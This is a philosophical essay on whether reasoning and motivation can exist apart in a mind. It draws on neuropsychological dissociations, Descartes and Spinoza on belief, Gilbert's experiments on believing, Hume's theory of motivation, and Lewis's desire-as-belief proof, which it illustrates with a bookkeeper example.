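# Can Reasoning and Motivation Be Separated in a Mind?

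## What reasoning, motivation and volition are, and what separating them would mean

Reasoning is how a mind works out what is true and what follows from it. Motivation is what moves a creature towards some outcomes and away from others. In ordinary life, people reason because they want something, and what they learn changes what they want. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a mind can have one without the other.

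Suppose a bookkeeper who reasons well lost every want she has, including hunger, curiosity, the wish to oblige whoever gave her the ledger, and the wish to get the total right. She might still be able to add up any column but have no motive to start. Or she might no longer be able to add at all, because adding up a column already means trying to get it right, and she can't try without wanting to. We can also ask the reverse question. If she kept her wants but lost her ability to work anything out, would she still want things or only thrash about?

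### Four faculties

The question relies on an old division of the mind. The psychologist Richard Lazarus counts motivation, emotion and cognition as the basic entities that psychology has always worked with, and borrows Ernest Hilgard's name for them, the "trilogy of the mind". In *A Picture of Mind*, the philosopher Colin McGinn instead lists cognition, conation (an old word for desire and appetite) and volition. Lazarus leaves out the will, and McGinn includes emotion under desire, so covering both lists takes four terms: cognition, emotion, motivation and volition.

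Cognition is perceiving, remembering, understanding and reasoning, the states and processes whose function is to represent how things are. Motivation is whatever moves a creature towards some outcomes and away from others, including desires, drives and goals. Volition is forming an intention, starting to carry it out and sustaining it, whether the intention is to move an arm or to think through a problem. A creature may have desires without volition. Affect is the feeling of pleasantness or unpleasantness.

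A woman wakes to smoke and knows that the house is on fire. She wants to leave, intends to go by the back stairs, and is afraid. Her husband, who is asleep, wants to live as much as she does but doesn't know about the fire. An old man downstairs knows and is terrified, but would rather die than abandon the house. His daughter knows, wants to leave and is afraid, but sits stunned and forms no intention to go. The firefighter who comes for her has done this many times and feels little. These cases show the differences between knowing, wanting, intending and feeling, though everyone in them has all four faculties to some degree.

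Motivation gives philosophers the most trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes six families of theories about what wanting is, and which one we choose affects whether wanting could exist on its own. The simplest theory says that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. Critics object that a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The usual fix is to say that a creature wants something when it is disposed to do whatever it *believes* will bring it about. This answers the objection, but it makes belief part of the definition of desire, so it is hard to see how a creature with no beliefs could want anything.

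Other theories draw these distinctions differently. On one view, which may go back to Socrates, wanting something is believing it good. Wants would then be a kind of belief, and nobody could take away all the bookkeeper's wants and leave all her beliefs. Galen Strawson ties desire to pleasure. He imagines creatures that feel pleased or displeased but have no disposition to act, and holds that they have desires. By the definitions above, they have affect but no motivation. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with a form of reward-based learning, so on his view a creature that can neither move nor feel could have a desire. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, list the idea that desires are motivational states as the main dogma of the field. The definition of motivation above is consistent with that idea. It is close to the account that Pettit (1998) describes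 in *Desire*, which characterises desire by its role, with belief, in producing action, whatever it feels like.

Philosophers also distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. A belief succeeds when it matches the world, and a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it. Since Elizabeth Anscombe, philosophers have compared this difference to the one between a statement and a command, but they still disagree about what the difference literally consists of.

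Volition is no easier to define. Roskies (2010), in *How Does Neuroscience Affect Our Conception of Volition?*, finds no agreed concept of it in philosophy or the sciences, and sorts the research into five strands: starting an action, intending, deciding, controlling or inhibiting, and the feeling of being the one who acts. Haggard (2019), in *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, gives an overlapping list of features and thinks that no single one is necessary, though several together may be enough. He considers only bodily movement because a movement, unlike a decision to think about something, is a measurable event. That limit is sensible in a laboratory, but it doesn't suit the bookkeeper example, where the act in doubt may be turning her mind to the ledger.

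Some psychologists do not treat volition as separate from motivation. *Becoming who you are*, a review that compares two theories of personality, traces the disagreement to Kurt Lewin and Narziss Ach. In Lewin's tradition, which self-determination theory continues, action results directly from choices based on what people expect and value. Personality systems interactions theory follows Ach and treats wanting and willing as distinct. McGinn gives a good reason to side with Ach when he points out that people can desire the impossible, such as never having been born, but cannot intend it.

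### What "separable" could mean

Someone who calls reasoning and motivation separable may mean any of four things:

- The concepts differ: to say what reasoning is, one need not mention wanting.
- A mind with one and none of the other is possible, in some creature somewhere.
- A mind that had both can lose one and keep the other.
- One can develop in a mind that never had the other.

Reasoning and motivation could be different concepts and still always occur together, just as shape and size are different concepts but every object with a shape has a size. Finding a single person who had lost all motivation and still reasoned would be more informative, because it would prove that a mind can reason without motivation. But even if an alien intellect could reason without wanting anything, human brains may be unable to work that way.

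The dependence may also run in only one direction. On Haggard's account, to act for a goal an agent must represent the goal, value it, realise that it has not yet been reached, and realise that the agent's own action could achieve it. Most of that is cognition, so volition of this kind needs cognition, but nothing in the account implies that cognition needs volition. Similarly, reasoning might need motivation even if motivation needs very little reasoning, as seems to be the case in a rat that wants to get away from a cat. Whether a mind can reason without motivation is therefore a separate question from whether it can be motivated without reasoning.

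Reasoning could depend on motivation constitutively or causally. The dependence is *constitutive* if wanting is part of what reasoning is, in which case every reasoner has wants. It is *causal* if wants get reasoning to develop, start or keep going but are distinct from it. Something other than wants might then have the same effect, just as lightning can start a fire without a match.

A dispute about pleasure shows how hard it can be to tell constitutive dependence from causal dependence. Schroeder and another philosopher, Carolyn Morillo, agree that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common source of the things people associate with desire. Morillo holds that activity in this system *is* pleasure, while Schroeder holds that it causes pleasure. The system is active when people feel pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes produces pleasure, but both facts fit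 both views. However, rats without their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, according to research reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and some pleasure-giving drugs work independently of the system. These findings favour Schroeder's view. Similarly, if reasoning and motivation always rose and fell together, that would be consistent with both kinds of dependence, but one sound case of reasoning without any motivation would refute constitutive dependence.

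A person can keep an ability without using it, as a swimmer does on dry land. Patients with loss of psychic self-activation, a syndrome in which people start almost no thought or action themselves but respond to prompts, appear to keep the ability to reason but mostly stop using it. Desires can also be present without being active. The Encyclopedia distinguishes occurrent desires, which are playing some part in the mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. A man may want new skates for months, though the desire has no effect on him for most of each day. So a patient who shows no sign of wanting anything this afternoon may still have many standing desires, and anyone who claims that he reasons "without motivation" has to specify which kind of desire he lacks.

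### What brain damage can show

Most of the evidence about loss comes from neurological patients. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. This alone doesn't show that the two abilities rely on separate systems. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's counterexample of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. A single damaged reading system can produce this pattern, because rare words are harder and a damaged system fails at harder tasks first. The same might hold for a patient who solves problems on request but never sets himself one, if setting a problem demands more of a single damaged system than solving one does.

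In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, the double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Research on memory shows why the second patient matters. In the dominant model of the 1960s, new material could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory, so long-term learning depended on short-term memory but not the reverse. Patient HM fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington came across KF, who had suffered a severe head injury. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet his long-term learning was normal. When Shallice first heard of the case, he told her it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists had to look for a route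 into long-term memory that bypassed short-term memory. A double dissociation between reasoning and motivation would require one patient who reasons but wants nothing, and another who wants and pursues things but cannot reason.

Two patients can show opposite patterns of scores even if reasoning and drive depend on the same system. Suppose that reasoning holds up until damage to that system is severe and then collapses, while drive declines in proportion to the damage. A mildly damaged patient might score 95 per cent on a test of reasoning and 75 on a test of drive, and a severely damaged patient might score 5 and 25. The first does better on reasoning than on drive, and the second does the reverse. Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each test. The first must score higher than the second on reasoning and lower on drive. Different amounts of damage to one system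 cannot produce that result, provided that more damage never improves performance, because the more severely damaged patient would not score higher on either test.

Even a result that passes this test supports separate systems only as the best available explanation, as Davies insists. Two tasks can dissociate in both directions while sharing most of their machinery, as long as each also has a little of its own. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater bases his doubts on an example of two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's real components. For reasoning and motivation, the shared machinery could be what is in dispute, since both patients might still have it. Clinical tests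 also detect abilities below the normal range, while the bookkeeper puzzle is about wants that have fallen to zero.

Losing drive and clear thinking together does not show that either needs the other. A stroke that abolishes drive and impairs thinking may have damaged two neighbouring regions.

Studying adults who have lost motivation cannot show whether reasoning could develop without it. Neuropsychologists who draw conclusions about normal minds from patients assume that brain damage can delete components of the mind but cannot add new ones, which Max Coltheart calls the subtractivity assumption. Without it, they could infer little about other people from a patient's surviving abilities. But the assumption also implies that a patient who still reasons after losing motivation is using machinery he had before, which he developed over decades of wanting things like milk, explanations and his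 teacher's approval. A man who lost every want at fifty and could still follow a proof would refute the claim that wanting is part of reasoning, but would leave open whether a child born without wants could ever learn to follow one. Evidence on that would have to come from minds that lacked motivation from the start, and striking dissociations are rare in children, whose impairments change as they grow.

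## Whether believing is an act of will

When a bookkeeper adds up a column and sees that it comes to 412, she believes that it does. Forming that belief may be an act of will, like signing the page, or it may simply happen when she sees the sum. If believing takes an act of will, a mind without volition could never draw a conclusion, however much it understood. René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza gave the classic opposing answers in the seventeenth century, and psychologists have since tried to decide between them with experiments.

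### Descartes and Spinoza on assent

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641; translation 2004), Descartes sorts his thoughts into kinds before asking which can be wrong. Some are like pictures of things, such as a goat or a chimera. He can't go wrong just by having one, since whichever animal he imagines, it is true that he imagines it. He can go wrong when he judges that something outside him resembles the picture. In the Fourth Meditation he assigns these steps to different faculties. The intellect presents ideas without affirming or denying anything, and the will affirms or denies them.

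Descartes divides the work this way partly for theological reasons. A God who is no deceiver would not have given him a faculty that goes wrong when he uses it properly, yet he often makes mistakes. He explains them by saying that his intellect is limited and his will is not, so he can accept or reject propositions he doesn't understand, and is then liable to error. To avoid this, he must withhold assent from anything he doesn't perceive clearly. Scott (2023), in *On Descartes' Notion of the Extensiveness of Intellect and Will*, calls this precept his "rule of truth".

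"Will" here is broader than "volition" as defined earlier. For Descartes, the will is the ability to accept or reject a proposition and also to pursue or avoid a goal. He thinks it is indivisible, which seems to imply that a person who lost all power to pursue goals would also lose the power to judge.

An obvious objection is that people can't believe things at will. If someone offered the bookkeeper a thousand pounds to believe that the column comes to 500, she could say so, but she couldn't believe it. Descartes would agree. When he realised that his asking whether anything exists proves that he does, he "couldn't help judging" that it was true. He says the judgement was still free, because nothing outside him forced it. Clear understanding produced a strong inclination in the will, and he thinks assent is freest when the reasons leave no room for hesitation. So the bribe doesn't refute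 him, but it does raise the question of what the will contributes when assent always follows clear understanding. The will's role is clearer when his understanding is incomplete and he can either guess or withhold judgement.

In Part II of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues that will and understanding are the same thing. He holds that there is no faculty of will over and above particular acts of affirming and denying, just as there is no stoniness over and above particular stones. Proposition 49 adds that these acts are nothing over and above ideas. His example is a triangle. Nobody can affirm that its three angles equal two right angles without having the idea of a triangle, and he claims that nobody can have that idea without affirming this about the angles. He infers that the affirmation belongs to the idea and, since he picked the example at random, that the same holds for every other affirmation.

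The second premise is doubtful. Children draw triangles for years before anyone tells them what the angles add up to. Spinoza might answer that their idea of a triangle is incomplete, but that would show only that fully understanding a triangle includes believing a theorem about it. The example is also atypical, because a theorem of geometry has to be true, whereas "the post has come" may be false, and people seem able to understand it without believing or disbelieving it.

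Spinoza has a better argument, which uses the example of a winged horse. His opponents say that a person can think of one without believing that it exists, so believing must be a further act. Spinoza replies that thinking of a winged horse already is affirming wings of a horse. A boy who imagined a horse, and had nothing else in his mind, would believe the horse was there. The rest of us don't, because we have another idea that rules the horse out or we are aware that we don't know enough. On this view, suspending judgement is noticing one's own ignorance, which doesn't require a free act of will. Spinoza supports this with the example of a dreamer, who cannot decide to doubt what he sees but does doubt it when he happens to dream that he is dreaming.

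If the bookkeeper lost her will, Descartes's account implies that she could still have the idea that the column comes to 412 but could never judge that it did. She would also make no mistakes, because she would have no opinions. Descartes therefore makes judgement depend constitutively on the will. On Spinoza's account, she has no separate faculty to lose. As long as she understands that the figures add up to 412, she believes it, even if she can no longer intend to get out of her chair. Spinoza says that will and intellect are one, but he explicitly uses "will" to mean affirming and denying, not desire. His view therefore leaves room for a mind that believes things without wanting anything.

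### Interrupting people as they learn

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, found a way to test part of this dispute experimentally. They compare the mind to a library that must separate fiction from non-fiction. One librarian puts red labels on fiction and blue labels on non-fiction. Another labels only the fiction. Once both have finished, asking them about a famous book won't reveal which system they use. But if someone adds a new novel to the shelves before they have read it, the first librarian will say he doesn't know what it is, and the second will take it for fact.

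In this comparison, Descartes describes the first library and Spinoza the second. If Spinoza is right, people accept whatever they understand and only afterwards mark some of it as false, so interrupting them before they do the marking should make them mistake falsehoods for truths but not truths for falsehoods. If Descartes is right, people understand a claim first and then judge it true or false, so there is no reason to expect an interruption to cause one mistake more than the other.

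In the first study, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. A screen showed them invented definitions such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. Afterwards the students tried to recall which definitions were true. Without an interruption, they correctly identified 55 per cent of both the true and the false definitions. With an interruption, they correctly identified 58 per cent of the true ones but only 35 per cent of the false ones.

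When Gilbert and colleagues included definitions that the students had never seen, the students wrongly called 8 per cent of them false and only 3 per cent true. Their guesses leaned towards "false", which counts against the explanation that they had forgotten the interrupted items and guessed "true".

The second study tested whether people start by believing what they read only because most of it is true, and would start by doubting it if they had reason to. Twenty women watched clips of smiling men and learned either before or after each clip whether the man's happiness was real. Interruption cut their success at identifying false smiles from 65 to 35 per cent and left their success with sincere ones roughly unchanged. Knowing beforehand that a smile was false did not prevent this drop. Gilbert and colleagues infer that people can't readily choose to start from disbelief, and this is as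 close as these experiments come to testing whether believing is an act of will. But each woman saw only one interrupted false smile that came with advance warning, so the inference rests on very few answers.

The third study involved no interruptions. Thirty students memorised facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged statements about it. They had speed-read some of the statements about ten seconds earlier, without being asked to judge them. Speed-reading a false statement lowered the rate at which students later judged it correctly from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent, while speed-reading a true one raised the rate from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent. Repetition alone can't explain this, because students who had judged a false statement the first time judged it more accurately the second time.

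The main result in each study was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though none by a wide margin. The students' tasks also did not test belief directly. In the first study, students had to recall which word had followed a sentence about twyrins, and they could succeed or fail at this without having any opinion about twyrins.

In 1993, Gilbert, Malone and Romin Tafarodi used a more lifelike task. Marsh and Yang (2017) report that participants played the judge in robbery cases and read crime reports that mixed true and false statements, having learned beforehand to tell which were true by how they were printed. According to *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005), which summarises this work and the 1990 studies, people tended to treat false information as true when they had a second task or were under time pressure.

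### Falsehoods that tell you something

Hasson and colleagues suspected that the result depended on an odd choice of falsehoods. If you learn that a twyrin is not a doctor, you still know almost nothing about it. The only way to remember this may be to store "a twyrin is a doctor" with a tag marking it as false, and an interruption could easily dislodge the tag. But if you learn that it is false that George owns a television, you know that he is unusual, and you can remember him as bookish without storing the original sentence. The 1993 team had deliberately chosen uninformative falsehoods so that participants could not convert a false statement into a true one.

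In their first experiment, 20 Princeton undergraduates saw faces paired with statements marked as true or false. Some statements would be uninformative if false, such as that the person drinks tea for breakfast. For these, a tone made the students more likely to remember a falsehood as a truth, as Gilbert had found. The tone had no such effect for statements that would be informative if false. This counts against the idea that people store every falsehood as a truth with a label marking it false. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people believe a statement for a moment when they first encounter it, which is all that Gilbert and colleagues attribute to Spinoza. The statement and its marking were on the screen together for four seconds before any tone sounded, which is long enough for someone to believe the statement and then reject it.

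The second experiment is harder to explain away, though it had only 16 participants. After each statement, a string of letters appeared, and the participant had to say as fast as possible whether it was an English word. People recognise a word faster when they already have something related in mind. When participants read that a man thinks things turn out for the best and were told this was true, they recognised words like "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average. They took 721 milliseconds when told it was false, and 698 when they were still waiting to find out. If people believed whatever they had understood until something corrected them, they should have recognised the words as quickly while waiting as when told the statement was true.

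That is a problem for the theory psychologists have named after Spinoza, but perhaps not for Spinoza's own view. He held that a person who is aware of not knowing has already suspended judgement, without an act of will. The boy in his example believes in the horse he imagines because he has nothing else in mind, but the Princeton undergraduates in the experiment knew that a verdict might come later.

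Prior knowledge may matter for the same reason. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out in *You don't have to believe* that most of the evidence for the two-stage model comes from experiments with made-up facts. People who have only just heard of glarks know little that would help them check a sentence about them, whereas most people who read that Paris is in Spain know immediately that it is false. A later review, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, collects experiments in which people spontaneously reject information. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Gilbert's original one: people with little relevant knowledge and little time tend to remember or treat as true what they have merely understood.

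Finding out whether people accept whatever they understand wouldn't settle whether acceptance is an act of will. If they do, a follower of Descartes can still say that the will assents out of habit, too quickly for anyone to notice. If they can understand a claim without accepting it, something more must lead them to accept it, but the evidence might do that without any help from the will. The experiments also didn't take away anyone's will. The tone used up students' time and attention, but they kept trying to follow the instructions, just as they did on trials without it.

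Gilbert's results suggest a possibility that neither philosopher had in mind. If believing takes no work but disbelieving does, a mind that could no longer make an effort would believe whatever it understood and have trouble giving any of it up. This would seriously impair its reasoning, since much of reasoning consists in ruling things out. But the work of disbelieving may not need to be willed, just as nobody has to decide to digest a meal.

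### Whether thinking is something we do

Assent comes at the end of a train of thought, and the will might matter more in the thinking that leads to it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke counts calculating, reasoning and judging as things people do. Galen Strawson disagrees in "Mental Ballistics" (2003), which *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli 2017) quotes at length and criticises. Strawson allows that a person acts when she sets her mind to a problem, concentrates, or clears her head so that something may come. After that she waits, and thoughts arrive through what he calls the "natural causality of reason". He compares this to throwing a dart, where the throw is the player's action but the dart's entering the board is not a second action.

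Strawson argues for this on two grounds: thinking feels this way to him when he pays attention to it, and nobody controls which thought comes to mind. For example, he decides to think something or other and finds himself thinking that swifts live their lives on the wing, though he hadn't decided to think that in particular.

Seli doubts that the feeling is good evidence, because Strawson's beliefs about agency may have produced it. People normally judge an action and its effect to be closer together in time than they are, and psychologists use the size of this error as an indirect measure of how much someone feels in control. In a 2014 experiment by Margaret Lynn and colleagues, the error was smaller among participants who had read essays against free will. That experiment involved bodily movements, and reading a few pages is very different from having a philosopher's settled convictions,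 so it shows at most that Seli's explanation is possible. Still, he is right that the feeling is weak evidence, since people who introspect on whether thinking feels active give different answers.

Seli's reply to the second argument is better. Strawson denies that thoughts are actions because we bring them about only by doing something else. But raising an arm also depends on nerves and muscles that run on their own once the process has started, as Strawson himself notes of much bodily movement. If that disqualifies thoughts, it also disqualifies raising an arm and almost everything else people do. Seli instead says that we do some things directly and others by starting a process. Not knowing beforehand which thought will come isn't a defect in our control either, because someone who already knew the answer wouldn't need to work it out.

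Much of this dispute is about which events count as actions, and Seli may be right about that without changing what we should expect of a mind that has lost its volition. He and Strawson largely agree that we start a process at will but don't choose its result. If the bookkeeper chose the total, she would be falsifying the accounts. She needs volition only to start adding, and something else might get her started, such as an employer asking what the column comes to.

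She may need to start more than once, though. Seli describes how he would divide 1,216 by 8. He makes an effort and gets as far as dividing 12 by 8, makes a little more effort and gets 1 with a remainder of 4, and continues this way until he reaches 152. If each step takes a new effort, a person without volition might see at once that 12 divided by 8 leaves 4 and yet never finish the division. So even if the will isn't involved in any single inference, a long calculation could depend on it throughout.

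Some of Strawson's examples, if he describes them correctly, show that thinking can even begin without an act of will. He wants some coffee and wonders where the filter papers are. He knows that he has to go to Charing Cross and finds himself thinking about the best way to travel. But he thinks of the filter papers because he wants coffee, and someone who had lost his wants along with his will might never think of them.

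## Whether beliefs and desires can exist without each other

Someone who wants coffee and believes the filter papers are in the cupboard will go to the cupboard. If they didn't want coffee, they would not go, even with the same belief. David Hume built a theory of action on observations like this, and many philosophers have concluded that beliefs and desires are separate states, either of which could occur without the other. Others hold that belief cannot be defined without mentioning desires. If they are right, a bookkeeper who lost all her desires would no longer believe anything about her ledger.

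### Hume's merchant

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume divides reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither can move anyone to act by itself. The first kind, which includes arithmetic, works out relations between ideas. In his example, a merchant adds up his account with someone to learn what sum will settle the debt. The total determines how much he pays but doesn't motivate him to pay. The second kind works out causes and effects. When a child learns that flames burn, this changes what she does only because she already dislikes pain. Hume thinks that if she were indifferent to both flames and their effects, knowing the connection between them could not affect her.

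Hume concludes that reason alone never produces an action. He adds that it can't oppose a desire either, because only an impulse can hold back another impulse. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In a debate in the magazine *Prospect*, Julian Baggini defends this remark by pointing out that reasoning may tell us which act would produce the most happiness but can't make us want people to be happy. Simon Jenkins objects that reasoning also helps us choose our ends, since we weigh our passions against their consequences. Reasoning does help us in this way, but Hume can explain this too by saying that the consequences put us off because we want to avoid them.

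Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, rebuilt the argument on direction of fit and tried to say what the phrase literally means. A belief tends to disappear when its owner perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist and disposes its owner to change things. If the bookkeeper believes that the office is warm, she will stop believing it when she feels the cold, but if she wants it to be warm, she will go on wanting this and will probably light the heater. Smith then argued that having a motive means having a goal, that a goal is a state the world has to fit, and that only desires are states of that kind. He concluded that every motive includes a desire and a belief about how to fulfil it, a view philosophers call the Humean theory of motivation.

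The theory is about what moves people, which may differ from what they have good reason to do. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of a man standing on someone's foot. He has a good reason to step off, but he stays because he wants to hurt the other person.

Holton also warns that the theory becomes trivial if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, because every action would then involve a desire by definition. A Humean has to make the stronger claim that desires have features of their own and that every motive includes a state with those features. Intentions may be a counterexample. A clerk who has decided to finish the filing by Friday may carry on after she has stopped wanting to, and she controls what she intends in a way she doesn't control what she wants. Smith's account of desire may also be too broad. Holton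 repeats Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he finds and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. The man is disposed to make it true that the radios are on, but it seems odd to say he wants them on.

None of this establishes whether a mind could have beliefs without any desires. Hume denied that there are necessary connections between distinct existences, and as Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*, he applied this to states of mind. He held that even in a perfectly rational person, no belief requires a corresponding desire. If so, then for any belief and any desire, there could be a mind with that belief and without that desire. It doesn't follow that there could be a mind with that belief and no desires at all, just as a choir can lose any one of its singers and still be a choir, but can't lose all of them. The merchant example shows that a belief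 has no effect on action without some desire, but it may still be impossible to have beliefs without having any desires.

### Judgements that move people by themselves

Immanuel Kant rejected Hume's view of action. He thought that a person could be moved to do the right thing just by judging that it was right, and that acting from a desire to be moral would corrupt the motive. In *Intellectual Isolation*, Fix defends a related view and quotes Kant's claim that "the will is nothing other than practical reason". His opponents think that we first judge what we ought to do and then decide what to do, using a different capacity for each. Two kinds of case support them. A walker who reaches a fork where both roads are equally good has no reason to judge one better, yet he takes one. And a man may judge that he should work on his paper but go dancing instead. In both cases the decision seems to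 involve something more than the judgement.

Fix replies that if judging and deciding belonged to different capacities, nobody could act *from* a judgement. His opponents could answer that a judgement may cause a decision without being one, so the dispute is over whether causing a decision is enough for someone to act from the judgement. But even if Fix is right, his view is compatible with reasoning without a will. He distinguishes practical reason, which answers the question "How am I to act?", from theoretical reason, which answers "What is the case?" A tree is as it is whatever anyone thinks about it, and knowing about the tree is theoretical. On his account, a mind with no will would lack practical reason, but nothing he says implies that it could not know about trees. He also thinks that animals without practical reason have wills of another kind.

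In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel makes a smaller concession to Hume. He accepts that people who act intentionally want to do what they are doing, but he thinks some of these wants result from seeing a reason. For example, a woman learns that she will need Italian next year, and so comes to want lessons. A Humean will say that she already wanted next year to go well. According to May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, brain research may at most establish that desires precede normal action, which opponents of Hume often accept anyway. The relevant evidence would concern whether desires must also precede beliefs about what one ought to do.

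If recognising reasons can create desires, as Nagel holds, a reasoner without wants might not stay that way for long. As soon as it considered what was worth doing, and judged correctly, it would begin to want something. It could remain without wants only if it never considered such questions, or if its judgements didn't create desires as they normally would.

Some philosophers go further than Nagel and say that certain judgements are themselves desires. Others have named these hybrid states "besires", and PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists besire theorists as one of the two main camps opposed to the Humean theory. The usual example is a moral judgement, such as "racism is wrong". It seems to be a belief, since it can be correct or mistaken, but it also seems to dispose whoever makes it to oppose racism.

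Smith argues that besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires, are impossible because no state can have both directions of fit. A perception that the state's content is false would have to make the state disappear, as it would a belief, and also leave it in place, as it would a desire. Holton points out that the belief and the desire have different contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not to change whether it is wrong. One state could therefore respond to evidence about whether racism is wrong and motivate her to reduce it. Smith can still argue that we don't need besires, because an ordinary belief and an ordinary desire together explain everything a besire would, but this doesn't prove that besires can't exist.

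The amoralist is a more direct challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes a person who seems rational and strong-willed and makes moral judgements, but remains utterly indifferent to them. If there could be such a person, moral judgements don't always motivate by themselves. Defenders of besires can reply that the amoralist only uses moral words as other people do, without really judging anything, and some patients with frontal brain damage may help to decide whether this is plausible. But even if moral judgements are besires, the point doesn't extend to most beliefs. Nobody claims that the belief that a column of numbers adds up to 412 is also a desire. A mind without motivation would have no moral beliefs if all of those are besires, but its arithmetic could be unaffected.

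### Lewis's proof

The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute one version of the view that beliefs about what is good are desires. In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a sequel (1996), he put the view into the mathematics of decision theory, which describes a rational person by two sets of numbers. Her *credences* are her degrees of belief, from 0 for something she is certain is false to 1 for something she is certain is true. Her *values* measure how much she wants each thing to be true, and we can scale these from 0 to 1 as well. The desire-as-belief thesis states that for any proposition A,

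value of A = credence that A is good.

If this were true, anyone who had opinions about what was good would automatically have desires of matching strength.

Lewis's simpler argument, from 1996, combines the thesis with an assumption about learning. In decision theory, the value of A is an average over the different ways in which A could turn out to be true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. The cases in which A is false don't enter into it. So it seems that learning that A is true shouldn't change how much a person values A, an assumption that Bradley and List call invariance. But once she has learned A, the thesis implies that her value for A equals her credence that A is good, *given A*. Before she learned it, her value for A equalled her credence that A is good. If the value hasn't changed, these two credences must be equal:

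credence that A is good, given A = credence that A is good.

A and "A is good" must be independent. The thesis is supposed to hold for every rational person at all times, so the two must also stay independent whatever that person learns, which is impossible except in trivial cases.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm may move to Leeds. Her credence that it will move is 0.5, her credence that moving would be good is 0.5, and she treats the two questions as independent. She wants the move to degree 0.5, so her desire fits the thesis so far. Then a reliable colleague tells her that the firm is moving, or that moving would be good, or both. This rules out the possibility that the firm is staying and moving would not be good, and leaves the other three possibilities equally likely.

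| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The firm moves, and moving is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The firm moves, and moving is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The firm stays, and moving is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The firm stays, and moving is not good | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Credence that moving is good** | **0.50** | **0.67** |
| **Credence that moving is good, given that the firm moves** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

The thesis implies that she must now want the move to degree 0.67. Combined with invariance, it also implies that she must want it to degree 0.5, and she can't want it to both degrees.

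The gap can be much larger. If the two credences start at *a* and *g*, the same news raises her credence that moving is good from *g* to *g*/(*a* + *g* − *ag*). Her credence that it is good given that the firm moves stays at *g*. When both start at 0.1, the first rises to about 0.53 and the second stays at 0.1. So, as Hájek and Pettit accept, it doesn't help to say that desires only roughly equal beliefs about the good.

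Hájek and Pettit respond to Lewis's proof by examining what "good" means. The proof assumes that "moving is good" is the same proposition before and after the colleague speaks, but on some theories of ethics it isn't. If "moving is good" means "I approve of moving", its truth depends on the speaker's attitudes, which may shift as she learns things. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since for any set of credences and values one can usually find some proposition whose credence happens to equal the value of A. Hájek and Pettit answer that respectable theories let the proposition vary without any trickery. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, say that the right act is the one with the best expected results, given the agent's own credences. What is right for the bookkeeper then changes with her credences.

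One problem with this reply is that people who seem to disagree about whether something is good may each be correctly reporting their own approval. Hájek and Pettit suggest that such people can still argue usefully if they assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude would then be a sign that one of them had gone wrong. The reply also does little to show whether cognition brings motivation with it. If believing that a thing is good is just believing that one approves of it, the link between that belief and desire is unsurprising, and a mind without wants could still know that it approved of nothing.

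*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) keeps the meaning of "good" fixed and looks instead at the colleague's news to the bookkeeper, which was a strange mixture of fact and evaluation. The paper separates the two by treating each possible world as a pair made up of a complete set of plain facts and a complete set of facts about value. If her credence in each pair is her credence in the plain facts multiplied by her credence in the evaluative ones, then learning a plain fact never changes her opinions about what is good. The thesis and invariance can then both hold for plain facts such as the move to Leeds, and they continue to hold as she learns more such facts.

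But people sometimes treat facts and values as connected. The bookkeeper may think that her directors would move the firm only if moving were a good idea. In such cases Bradley and List would give up invariance, because they see nothing strange in valuing the move differently after learning that it will happen. Lewis would answer that the value she gave the move already took account of how good it would be if it happened. Invariance may have a more serious problem than either side thought, because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis was using. But the same paper also refutes, without assuming invariance, every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

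Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) proposes an alternative that decision theory allows, in which a rational person wants a thing in proportion to its *expected* goodness. If an option has an even chance of being worth 10 or 2, she values it at 6. Broome thinks both Hume's followers and his opponents should accept this. So even if Lewis's result is sound and rules out equating each desire with a single fixed belief, rational desires may still depend systematically on beliefs about the good.

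The result also doesn't show whether a mind could have beliefs without desires, because the theory assumes that every agent has both credences and values. The closest it has to a mind without desires is an agent who values everything equally. On the desire-as-belief thesis, such an agent must think everything equally likely to be good.

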